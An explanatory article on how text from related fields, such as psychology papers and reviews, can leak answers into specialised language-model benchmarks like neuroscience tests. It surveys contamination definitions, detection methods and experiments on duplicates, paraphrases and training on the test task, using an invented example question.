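# Indirect data leakage from related fields into specialised benchmarks

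## What is indirect leakage from a related field?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. A specialised benchmark takes its questions from a single discipline, such as neuroscience or tax law, which is called its target field. Researchers treat the score as a measure of how well a model handles that discipline, including findings that were not in its training text. Psychology is a related field of neuroscience because researchers in both study memory, read each other's papers and use many of the same experiments. Indirect leakage occurs when a model's training text reveals all or part of the answer to a test question without containing the question itself. This text can come from a related field. Even if the builders of a neuroscience benchmark keep every neuroscience journal out of the training text, psychology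 papers in that text may still report the results.

Almost no one has measured indirect leakage by adding one related field to the training data, or removing it, and checking how a specialised benchmark score changes. Most of the evidence comes instead from experiments on invented facts, rewritten papers, and general tests whose source pages are on the open web. These experiments make the mechanism credible, but how much it adds to a neuroscience score, for example, is mostly inference.

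### How training text turns into test answers

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, the training corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i}; \theta)$$

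Here $P(t_i \mid t_{<i}; \theta)$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lee, Huang and colleagues note in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) that during this stage a model can learn something only by predicting tokens in documents that contain it. The formula has no term for the discipline a document comes from. Developers usually then tune the model to follow instructions, and the text used for that is also part of the training corpus.

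Direct contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the corpus, is the plainest way for a test to lose its meaning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe case. The experimenters gave four base models (models that have not yet gone through instruction tuning) questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a typing error in the original. When the reproduced questions were marked wrong, its HumanEval score fell from 100 to under 4, and its average over all 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first of the four models to last. The lower figure is probably too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the problems unaided, but nobody can tell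 from the score how many. Indirect leakage creates the same doubt and leaves less evidence, because a model that learned a finding from a review article has no test question to reproduce.

Researchers use three measurements to look for leakage. One is n-gram overlap, which counts the runs of n consecutive words or tokens shared by a test question and a training text; runs of 13 are a common choice. Developers use it for decontamination, the removal of training text that matches test items. It is exact and takes little compute, but it misses copies in which a few words have been changed.

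Embedding similarity compares meaning instead. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. Two texts on the same subject can score close to 1 even if they share few words. But a text can score high because it covers the same subject as a benchmark question, without revealing anything that helps answer it.

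Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Unusually low perplexity on a test question is weak evidence that the model was trained on it, because predictable prose also has low perplexity.

### One question and four psychology texts

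Suppose that a neuroscience benchmark contains the following question. The study is invented.

> Volunteers memorised where matching cards lay on a grid while the room smelled of cedar. That night, researchers released the smell again during deep sleep, and the hippocampus became more active. The next morning, which cards did the volunteers recall better than a group that slept without the smell? (A) Those they had learned weakly. (B) Those they had learned well. (C) Both, equally. (D) Neither.

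The right answer is A. The question-writer took it from a neuroscience paper whose abstract contains this sentence: "Re-exposure to the odour during slow-wave sleep increased hippocampal activity and selectively improved recall of weakly encoded pairs." The benchmark's builders have kept that paper out of the training corpus, along with everything else from neuroscience journals. Four psychology texts are still in it:

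- (a) A paper on study habits quotes the sentence from the abstract word for word.
- (b) A review article restates the finding: a smell from the evening's study session, released again at night, seems to rescue the memories that were shakiest at bedtime.
- (c) A psychology laboratory reports a similar experiment of its own. Students learned foreign words and heard some of them played softly while they slept. They gained most on the words they had got wrong the night before. The report mentions no smell, no brain scan and no cedar study.
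- (d) A textbook chapter on sleep and study talks about the hippocampus, deep sleep, smells and recall, but never about what happens when a cue returns at night.

The quotation gives the answer in the source's own words, but a string search for the test question would miss it. The quoted sentence has 18 words and therefore six 13-word sequences, none of which appear in the question. The two do not share even a pair of consecutive words. A search for the abstract would find the quotation, if the builders thought to run one. Some benchmarks reuse sentences from the source as test items, and for those the same quotation would be direct contamination. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between direct contamination and indirect leakage.

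Lee and colleagues found that training a model on rewrites of a document improved its answers to multiple-choice questions more than training it on the document itself. They took 36 documents that were too recent to be in the model's corpus (computer science papers, US appellate opinions and medical case reports) and had a language model rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a forum exchange. They then continued training OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, on either the originals or the rewrites, using the same amount of text. In the version of the experiment closest to ordinary pre-training, accuracy on facts stated in the documents rose from 34.3% to 37.2% with the originals and to 42.3% with the rewrites. On questions that required combining facts, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 42.1% with the originals and to 50.9% with the rewrites. The rewrites produced these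 larger gains even though they contained the answer wording less often. Training on the originals was better for predicting the exact words that finish a sentence.

So the review may contaminate a multiple-choice benchmark as much as the quotation does. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Models trained on one repeated sentence often came close to the right answer without quite giving it, so they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Training on varied restatements cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Such experiments expose models to the material heavily, though. In the main runs by Lee and colleagues, the new material appeared at every one of 100 training steps, and each rewrite covered a whole document. A real review might give the cedar study one sentence, and the model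 might see it only once.

The experiment with foreign words is harder to classify. It did not involve smells, but a reader who knew its result would pick A by analogy and would be right. If the result had been the opposite, the same reader would have picked B. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created a similar situation with invented events. They mixed news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about those events into ordinary web text, at 5% of the total, and trained several models on the mixture without showing them any questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the events rose, and web text alone had no such effect. But accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. They could not determine why. The models may have learned how such stories usually go, or the invented events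 may have resembled one another more than intended. Both explanations have counterparts in science, where similar studies often have similar results.

The last case, the textbook chapter, is topical text, which covers the question's subject but doesn't contain the answer. It should make the whole question less surprising to the model, but it would lower the perplexity of all four options by about the same amount, so the model would still choose the same option. The little direct evidence supports this. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the texts closest to a set of reasoning puzzles, as measured by embedding similarity, brought almost no gain when none of the texts was a semantic duplicate. A semantic duplicate is an example in different words that is enough to teach the solution.

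### The routes into the corpus

A finding rarely appears only in the paper that first reported it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) spread facts about each invented entity across 200 to 300 short documents in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, to imitate how facts are scattered in real corpora. Scientific results spread in a few common ways.

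The shortest route is through preprints and companion papers. The cedar study may sit on a preprint server under an earlier title, and its authors may have published the behavioural half separately in a psychology journal. A filter based on a list of neuroscience journals would miss both. Preprints are also a substantial source of training data. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large corpora and found that arxiv.org alone supplied more than 12% of RedPajama, an open corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama.

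Later papers then cite the result, usually in a single clause that omits the method and states the outcome, which is the part useful to a test-taker. How much a model learns from these citing sentences remains a guess, but Lee and colleagues tested the opposite direction by adding the older works that a source paper or judicial opinion cites to the training mix. Models then learned the source's facts better than they did from paraphrases of the source alone. The same quantity of further paraphrase would have brought most of this benefit. Part of the benefit may also have come from wording, since the cited works contained the answers to factual questions about twice as often as background textbooks did.

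Some papers belong to two disciplines. In *IDRBench*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) counted the labels that authors had chosen for nearly 2.5 million arXiv papers. About 85% had labels from only one discipline. Of the roughly 360,000 others, 93% combined exactly two. Anyone who removes a target field by label must decide what to do with these papers, and a rule that checks only the first label will keep many of them.

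Shen and colleagues also offer evidence that models have already learned the literature behind interdisciplinary work. Their benchmark gives a model the titles and abstracts of two papers from different fields and asks whether combining them would produce a promising idea. On 200 pairs, they compared this input with the papers' full text, which should improve results if the model has not already learned what the papers contain. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, four of the five models did worse with the full text (Llama 3.3 fell from 0.795 to 0.723) and one did marginally better (o3-mini rose from 0.683 to 0.699). Shen and colleagues conclude that what the models learned in pre-training already includes the papers or overlaps heavily with them.

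That conclusion may well be true, since the paired papers are older works that other papers cite, but the comparison does not establish it. An abstract may contain everything the task requires, and a long input can distract a model. Running the same comparison on papers too new to be in any of the models' training data would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Textbooks and exam questions spread between fields just as easily, because neighbouring courses teach the same classic experiments. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in both RedPajama and The Pile, another widely used corpus, was the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, at 28 million tokens. Such a reference work restates findings on memory for readers outside neuroscience, and no list of neuroscience journals would include it. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models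 can learn from textbooks, had to remove each problem it used from the training copies, along with the worked solution and any entry in the answer key or a separate solution manual. This was possible because the problems came from eleven known books. A benchmark builder working with a web-scale corpus does not know which books in other disciplines print the same exercise.

Forums and blogs, where students post questions and strangers answer them, are another source of leakage. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that questions from widely used benchmarks often appear there. Benchmark builders also take material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, and developers train models on the same sites.

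Synthetic rewriting increases this leakage. Developers now use language models to turn existing documents into new training text, and a rewritten psychology review repeats the cedar finding in new words. The rewriting doesn't require a strong model. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with eleven generator set-ups, and every one produced text that worked better than paraphrases for teaching the facts. The best results came from the generator with the least knowledge of the subjects. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) lists such synthetic variants, along with paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions, among the material that remains after developers remove exact copies of test questions.

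Journal lists and string matching, the two usual precautions, fail here because they sort text by where it appeared and by its wording, while a leak depends on what the model can work out from the text. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets, counting a test example as present if all its input fields appeared in one document. They did not find 67 of the sets, which is good evidence against wholesale copying, but their search would have missed all four psychology texts. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates of programming problems that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed.

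### GAPERON's search for source pages

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of benchmarks in a real corpus. They did so after the smallest of their GAPERON models, a family of open French-English models, fell well behind its competitors early on in two tests, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Both tests ask a model to continue a passage taken from public text. LAMBADA's passages come from a collection of books that the team had left out of its training data for copyright reasons. HellaSwag's come from the how-to website WikiHow and the captions of a video dataset, ActivityNet. The competitors may simply have been trained on this text.

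To find out, the team searched the training data of OLMo-2. For each HellaSwag question from WikiHow, they looked for the last sentence of the prompt followed directly by the correct continuation. They found at least one exact match for 19% of the questions, with a median of 12 copies. Then they compared accuracy, in per cent, on the different groups of questions:

| Model | ActivityNet | WikiHow, all | WikiHow, matched in OLMo-2's data |
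|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.2 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 59.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| CroissantLLM | 50.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| GAPERON-Young-1.5B | 48.8 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

Strong models had their largest lead on the WikiHow questions, as one would expect if they had read WikiHow. OLMo-2 also gained the most on the matched questions, scoring 4.3 pp above its WikiHow average. But GAPERON and Gemma, which did not train on OLMo-2's corpus, gained 2.1 pp and 1.9 pp on the same questions. Either their own corpora contain many of the same pages, or the matched questions are a little easier. Godey and colleagues could not say whether the wider gaps between models come from leakage or from strong models being better at this sort of text.

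They had the same difficulty with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. An exam-practice website had published a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations, and the site's pages were in OLMo-2's training data. The team searched for the text of every MMLU question and found 24% of them in that data, compared with 1% in the data of the earlier OLMo-1. Both figures are rough, because the search can match a stock phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?" by accident and can miss a reformatted question.

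The filters that developers use to select high-quality web pages may account for part of the rise. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark questions into about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four such filters. The filter used for OLMo-2's data placed every MMLU question in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that 5% makes leaked questions like these about 20 times as common in the corpus. The filters rank exam-like text highly whatever its discipline, so psychology revision notes would presumably pass as easily as neuroscience ones.

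OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the questions that the team had found than on the rest. The gap was 6.4 points for EuroLLM-9B, which comes from a different developer, and 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Similar gaps in models trained on different data are hard to attribute to leakage from one corpus. Questions that circulate on the web may be easier or more standard than the others. Models may also have seen their content in other settings, a possibility that Godey and colleagues mention and that would be indirect leakage. In the social sciences, where the team had noticed more accidental matches, the gap nearly vanished or reversed for most models.

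Their comparison has a further weakness when the leak comes from a related field. An exact search misses a question whose answer appears only in a psychologist's paraphrase, so the question counts as not found. If such questions are common, the group used as the clean baseline is partly contaminated, and the gap between the groups understates how much leakage contributes. Easier questions in the found group have the opposite effect, making the gap overstate it. Separating the two effects would require training the same model twice, with and without the pages in question, which is very expensive at the scale of OLMo-2.

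## When does learning from related text count as contamination?

Training the same model with and without the extra pages would show how much they raised its score. Whether that rise counts as contamination depends on the definition, and the four psychology texts about the cedar study are a source of contamination under some of the definitions researchers use but not under others.

### Definitions of contamination

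The narrowest definition compares two sets. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, start from it before adding other types, such as reworded test items. Contamination occurs when

$$D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} \neq \varnothing$$

which means that at least one item is in both the training data and the test data. None of the psychology texts contains the cedar question, so by this standard the corpus is clean.

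Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, define contamination as any breach of the data controls that an experiment's protocol requires. They distinguish three kinds. Guideline contamination means the model was trained on the instructions that annotators followed to label the test data. Raw-text contamination means it was trained on the text that the test was made from, without the labels. Annotation contamination means it was trained on the labels themselves. The quotation in the paper on study habits is raw-text contamination, because the question-writer worked from that sentence. The review article fits none of the three kinds, because its author wrote new sentences. It would still have breached the protocol if the builders had banned all text that reports the result, but they banned only the source paper and neuroscience journals.

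The raw-text category suits some tests better than others. One example from Sainz and colleagues is a test in which models mark the names in Wikipedia text. A model that has read the article still has to work out most of the labels, whereas the raw text for the cedar question gives the answer.

Palavalli and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count as contamination "any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct label" of at least one test example. They include reworded text, so if a benchmark asks for a summary of a book, a different summary of that book in the training data counts. The review of the cedar study is a similar case.

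Palavalli and colleagues don't count three other ways that training can raise a score as contamination. These are general understanding of language, prior task understanding (skill at a type of task that a model learned from other data), and transductive learning, where the model has seen the test's inputs but not the answers. The textbook chapter on sleep teaches vocabulary and background, so it isn't contamination. They do count transductive learning as contamination when a test is scored by perplexity, because the text is then both question and answer. This matters for a benchmark like BrainBench, in which a model must prefer a real neuroscience abstract to a copy with altered results.

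Palavalli and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether training on the foreign-word experiment counts as contamination. The experiment provides a signal for answer A, but it is also a related study that could teach a model how such experiments tend to turn out, and they say that training on related datasets is not contamination. They describe prior task understanding as something a model learns from sources that are not contamination, which is circular when the question is whether the source is contamination.

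Spiesberger and colleagues look for semantic duplicates, and they count a training item as one if it is enough to teach the solution. They designed this criterion for puzzles and programming problems. A harder training problem that includes the test problem counts, but one that solves only part of it does not. If the criterion is applied to facts, the quotation and the review count. The foreign-word experiment does not, because a reader would also have to assume that smells work like spoken words.

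The table applies the four definitions in the order above.

| Psychology text | Contains a test item | Contains source text or labels | Signals the right answer | Is enough to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quotation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Review article | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Foreign-word experiment | No | No | Unclear | No |
| (d) Textbook chapter | No | No | No | No |

Partial leaks cause further disagreement. Suppose a review reports only that the smell helped with some cards and not with others. This rules out options C and D, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from a quarter to a half, but it isn't enough to answer the question.

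A general rule is a harder case for the functional test. Suppose a textbook states that cues replayed during sleep rescue weak memories more than strong ones, but never mentions the cedar study. The cedar question is a special case of this rule, so a model could answer it from the textbook alone. Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately count training items that are more general than the test item. That seems reasonable for a programming exercise whose solution a model can reuse. But in science, applying a general rule to a new case is a large part of what people mean by understanding a subject.

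Some researchers define contamination by its effect instead. According to Cheng and colleagues, Dekoninck and colleagues count an overlap between training and test data as contamination only if it improves performance. Under this definition, nobody could classify the four texts just by reading them.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, includes in its account of leakage the older idea that samples from a common source can end up in both the training and test data. This describes leakage from related fields well, since the review and the cedar question both come from the cedar paper. A builder could look for such pairs by tracing citations, but this would also flag reviews that cite the paper without giving its result.

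### What the score is supposed to show

The right definition of contamination depends on what researchers want to conclude from the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an approach from psychological and educational testing that treats validity as a property of how people interpret or use a score, not of the test itself. Researchers have to specify the inference they want to draw before they can ask whether the evidence supports it.

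Some benchmarks come with a separate set of training questions. Sainz and colleagues argue that a developer who trains a model on those questions can still compare it fairly with other models that used them, but can no longer claim that the model does the task without practice. They therefore do not accept GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, as a result without practice, because OpenAI trained the model on part of the GSM8K training set.

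Suppose the claim is that a model has learned the main findings about sleep and memory. The review article is fair study material, as it would be for a student. Learning the finding from psychologists would not undermine the claim, though memorising the letter A without the finding would. The score could still be biased, because a benchmark covers only a sample of a field's findings. If reviewers and question-writers both favour famous results, the model will have learned the tested findings better than the untested ones, and its score will overstate how much of the field it has learned. Any estimate of the size of this effect in practice would be a guess.

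If the claim is that the model can predict results that nobody has published, the same review is a leak. Let $q$ be the share of questions whose results have leaked, $a_L$ the model's accuracy on those questions and $a_C$ its accuracy on the rest. Its score is

$$S = q\,a_L + (1-q)\,a_C$$

If the results for 30% of the questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those questions right and 60% of the others, it scores 72%. But 60% is the better estimate of its accuracy on experiments that scientists will run next year, assuming that the leaked questions were otherwise no easier or harder than the rest.

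For a claim about prediction, the date of a text matters more than its discipline. A prediction of the cedar result can fairly use the foreign-word experiment if that experiment appeared before the cedar study, because scientists also predict results by analogy with earlier ones. If the experiment appeared later, nobody could have used it to predict the cedar result, and the psychologists may have designed it with that result in mind.

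A claim that the model can solve new kinds of problem is harder to support. An earlier experiment with foreign words would weaken it too, because the cedar question would then be a familiar problem with a smell in place of a word. Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation shallow when training on duplicates of some benchmark items also improves accuracy on held-out items, but not on a control benchmark that tests a similar skill. They saw this pattern in some of their experiments. The model has learned something in such cases, since it does better on questions it has seen no copy of, but the gain is poor evidence of a broader ability.

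### Training on the test task

Text from a related field can also raise a score without revealing any finding, by giving a model practice at the benchmark's type of question. Psychology exam papers would teach it to choose among four lettered options, which would also help on a neuroscience exam. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge about the test task during training. Developers do this when they add question-and-answer data to pre-training or choose training data by checking which mixture improves benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

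To measure the distortion, they tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used to pre-train it, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The threshold $c_e$ is the point where models start to beat guessing, $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement after that, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

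They then trained every model on the same examples for each test before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to about half a point on each test and was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave this training only to copies of the larger older models. The copies then outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones, and this lead disappeared after both copies and originals were trained further.

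Another check separated knowledge from skill at multiple-choice questions. A "cloze" test measures the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. On MMLU in this form, the newer models led by less than one point. HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, are normally cloze tests. Newer models had no significant lead on either until the researchers listed the options, and then they led by 11 and 12 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

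Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when every model was first trained on each benchmark's training questions. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. For the two medical benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.62 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a ranking of models' potential, and recommend testing without this extra training when the aim is to measure how a model performs as released.

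The method requires practice questions, and they used only benchmarks with at least 1,000. Many specialised benchmarks have none. The choice of practice questions also matters. When Wang and Heckel (2026, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*) trained one model on four different sets of reasoning examples, its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs one question with a known answer, to teach the format. The model then answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The model therefore sees the test questions but not the correct answers. Palavalli and colleagues would not call this contamination, but some other researchers would. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and found that they did almost as well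 on the other half.

With this method, fine-tuned versions of a mathematics model lost almost all of their average 27-point lead over the original, though a version trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. On a clinical benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from a patient's records, MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. So a specialised score can be too low because the model doesn't know the format, or too high because it has seen the results.

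Giving every model equal practice on other questions would probably not remove indirect leakage, because a model trained on the review would still retain the cedar result. If one model's lead disappears with practice, leaked findings are unlikely to have caused much of it, but a lead that remains could come from leaked findings, wider knowledge or better reasoning.

### Should models have seen everything?

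Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a fundamental objection to research like theirs, which is that developers may no longer be aiming only for models that can handle unfamiliar problems. Developers could instead train a model on every common task, so that few problems are unfamiliar to it. If the resulting model is useful, it may not matter whether it worked out the cedar result or learned it from a psychology review.

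They accept that this is a valid aim, but reply that standard machine-learning theory assumes test examples are separate from training examples, so anyone who gives up that separation should say so. They add that a model that fills the gaps between known examples perfectly may still not be a practical substitute for one that can handle new cases.

In the funding proposal *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, Leech points out that scores could be rising because models generalise better, because a growing training corpus covers more of the tested material, or both. Even new tests may not distinguish these explanations. At least 3 of the 15 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest meant to be novel, had close variants online when people sat the exam.

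The objection is persuasive when people use the model as a reference work. In the earlier example, a neuroscientist who asks about published findings should expect 72% accuracy, provided that the corpus covers those findings as well as it covers the benchmark's. But no corpus contains the results of experiments that haven't been run, so a neuroscientist who asks the model to predict those results should expect 60%. Training on a wider range of text might raise that figure too, by giving the model more studies to reason from, but the model's accuracy on the leaked questions doesn't show by how much.

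## Must related text contain the answer to raise a score?

Of the four psychology texts, the review article reveals the cedar result, while the textbook chapter only covers the same subject. A benchmark builder can try to find and remove such reviews, but this would achieve little if textbook chapters raised the score just as much, because the builder would have to remove most of psychology. The closest experiments compared training text that contains an answer with text that doesn't, though they did not use two academic disciplines. Their results depend largely on whether a question calls for a skill or a fact.

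### Other questions from the same test

Palavalli and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison for *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They split each of five datasets into equal training, test and "in-domain" parts. They then continued pre-training one copy of GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards, on the test part and another on the in-domain part, with each part mixed with 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Both copies then learned the task from the training part. A baseline copy skipped the extra pre-training.

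"In-domain" here means more questions from the same dataset. For a neuroscience benchmark, the equivalent would be a second batch of questions by the same writers, which would be much closer to the test than psychology text is.

| Dataset | Measure | Baseline | In-domain part added | Test part added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | ROUGE-L | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | ROUGE-L | 25.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
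| XSum (one-line summaries) | ROUGE-L | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | Exact match | 41.8 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Children's Book Test (missing words) | Exact match | 19.4 | 44.2 | 52.1 |

On all three summary datasets, the two kinds of extra text gave similar scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording a model reproduces in the same order. The in-domain part produced 92% of the test part's gain on SQuAD and 76% on the Children's Book Test. Most of the apparent benefit of contamination therefore came from exposure to related text, though seeing the actual questions added another 8 points on the Children's Book Test.

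Rewording the leaked answers made little difference to the model's scores. When Palavalli and colleagues replaced the official answers in the test part with ones written by GPT-3.5, the model still scored 52.7 on SQuAD and 49.6 on the Children's Book Test.

These results are weaker evidence about a question like the cedar one, because both question-answering tests supply a passage to read. A model can find the answer there instead of remembering it, so practice at finding answers helps more than a leaked answer does. In one variant, the researchers removed the passages from the extra training text and left only the questions and answers. On SQuAD, the model trained on the test answers in this form scored 38.8, below the baseline. The researchers add that larger models memorise more than GPT-2 does, so leaked answers might help them more.

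### Duplicates against similar text

Spiesberger and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They used MuSR, which asks for conclusions from long stories such as murder mysteries; ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles; and MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. They split each test in half, fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half (the seen half) and held out the other. The seen halves contained 125, 500 and 210 items, respectively.

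Some duplicates were exact. Others were semantic duplicates, which the researchers made by rebuilding the MuSR stories, rewording the programming problems, or shuffling, paraphrasing and re-theming the logic puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's post-training data that had the highest embedding similarity to the test items. Each test also had a control benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, the science test ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

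The table gives accuracy in per cent. A range covers several versions of the training text.

| Test | Fine-tuning text | Seen half | Held-out half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar text | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
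| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, while training on similar text hardly changed it. The gain from duplicates was as large on held-out stories, which the model had not trained on in any version, as on the stories it had seen. The model must have learned how to solve MuSR stories in general, and knowing the solution to a particular story added nothing measurable, so the result is not strong evidence that training text must contain the answer. Worked solutions from a better teacher model brought further gains, which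 fits this explanation.

This result agrees with the GPT-2 experiments, even though Palavalli reports that in-domain text raises scores almost as much as test items do and Spiesberger reports that similar text doesn't raise them. Palavalli's in-domain text and Spiesberger's duplicates both gave the model practice on the same kind of problem as the test, while the similar text did not.

The best matches for MuSR weren't very similar to it, either, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The researchers found no MuSR-like problems in the post-training data or in the part of the pre-training data they searched. For the cedar question, this is closer to comparing the review with a chapter on nutrition than with the chapter on sleep. The experiment can't show what would happen with stories that closely resemble MuSR's but need different reasoning.

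ZebraLogic had closer matches, mostly logic puzzles of the same type but much easier. Training on the most similar texts cut accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. The easy puzzles may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early. Training on semantic duplicates didn't help either, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how much the altered puzzles and their solutions differed from the real test. The held-out half was not fully unseen, because Olmo 3's original training data already contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word.

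MBPP gives the clearest sign that having the particular answer matters. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the held-out half. Similar text also raised it by 2.4 points. Semantic duplicates raised the two halves more evenly, by 8.7 and 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the second gain could be partly noise. HumanEval also rose by 11.7 points, so the semantic duplicates seem to have made the model better at Python generally, which is hard to call contamination.

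The flat control scores for the other two tests are weaker evidence than they look. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so better puzzle-solving would not necessarily raise scores on it.

### A more realistic dose

A model trained only on duplicates sees far more of them than it would in any ordinary corpus, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment in which duplicates made up a small part of the data. They estimated from their search of Olmo 3's corpus that each MBPP problem has roughly four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied that rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen items. Another version used exact duplicates, and a clean version used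 none. They trained the base models Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on each version.

After ten passes through the data, the models trained with semantic duplicates outscored their clean counterparts by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points respectively on the held-out half, and by 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points on the seen half. The difference between the two leads, 3 to 6 points, is a rough estimate of how much a duplicate of a particular item adds to practice on the others, so most of the benefit again came from practice.

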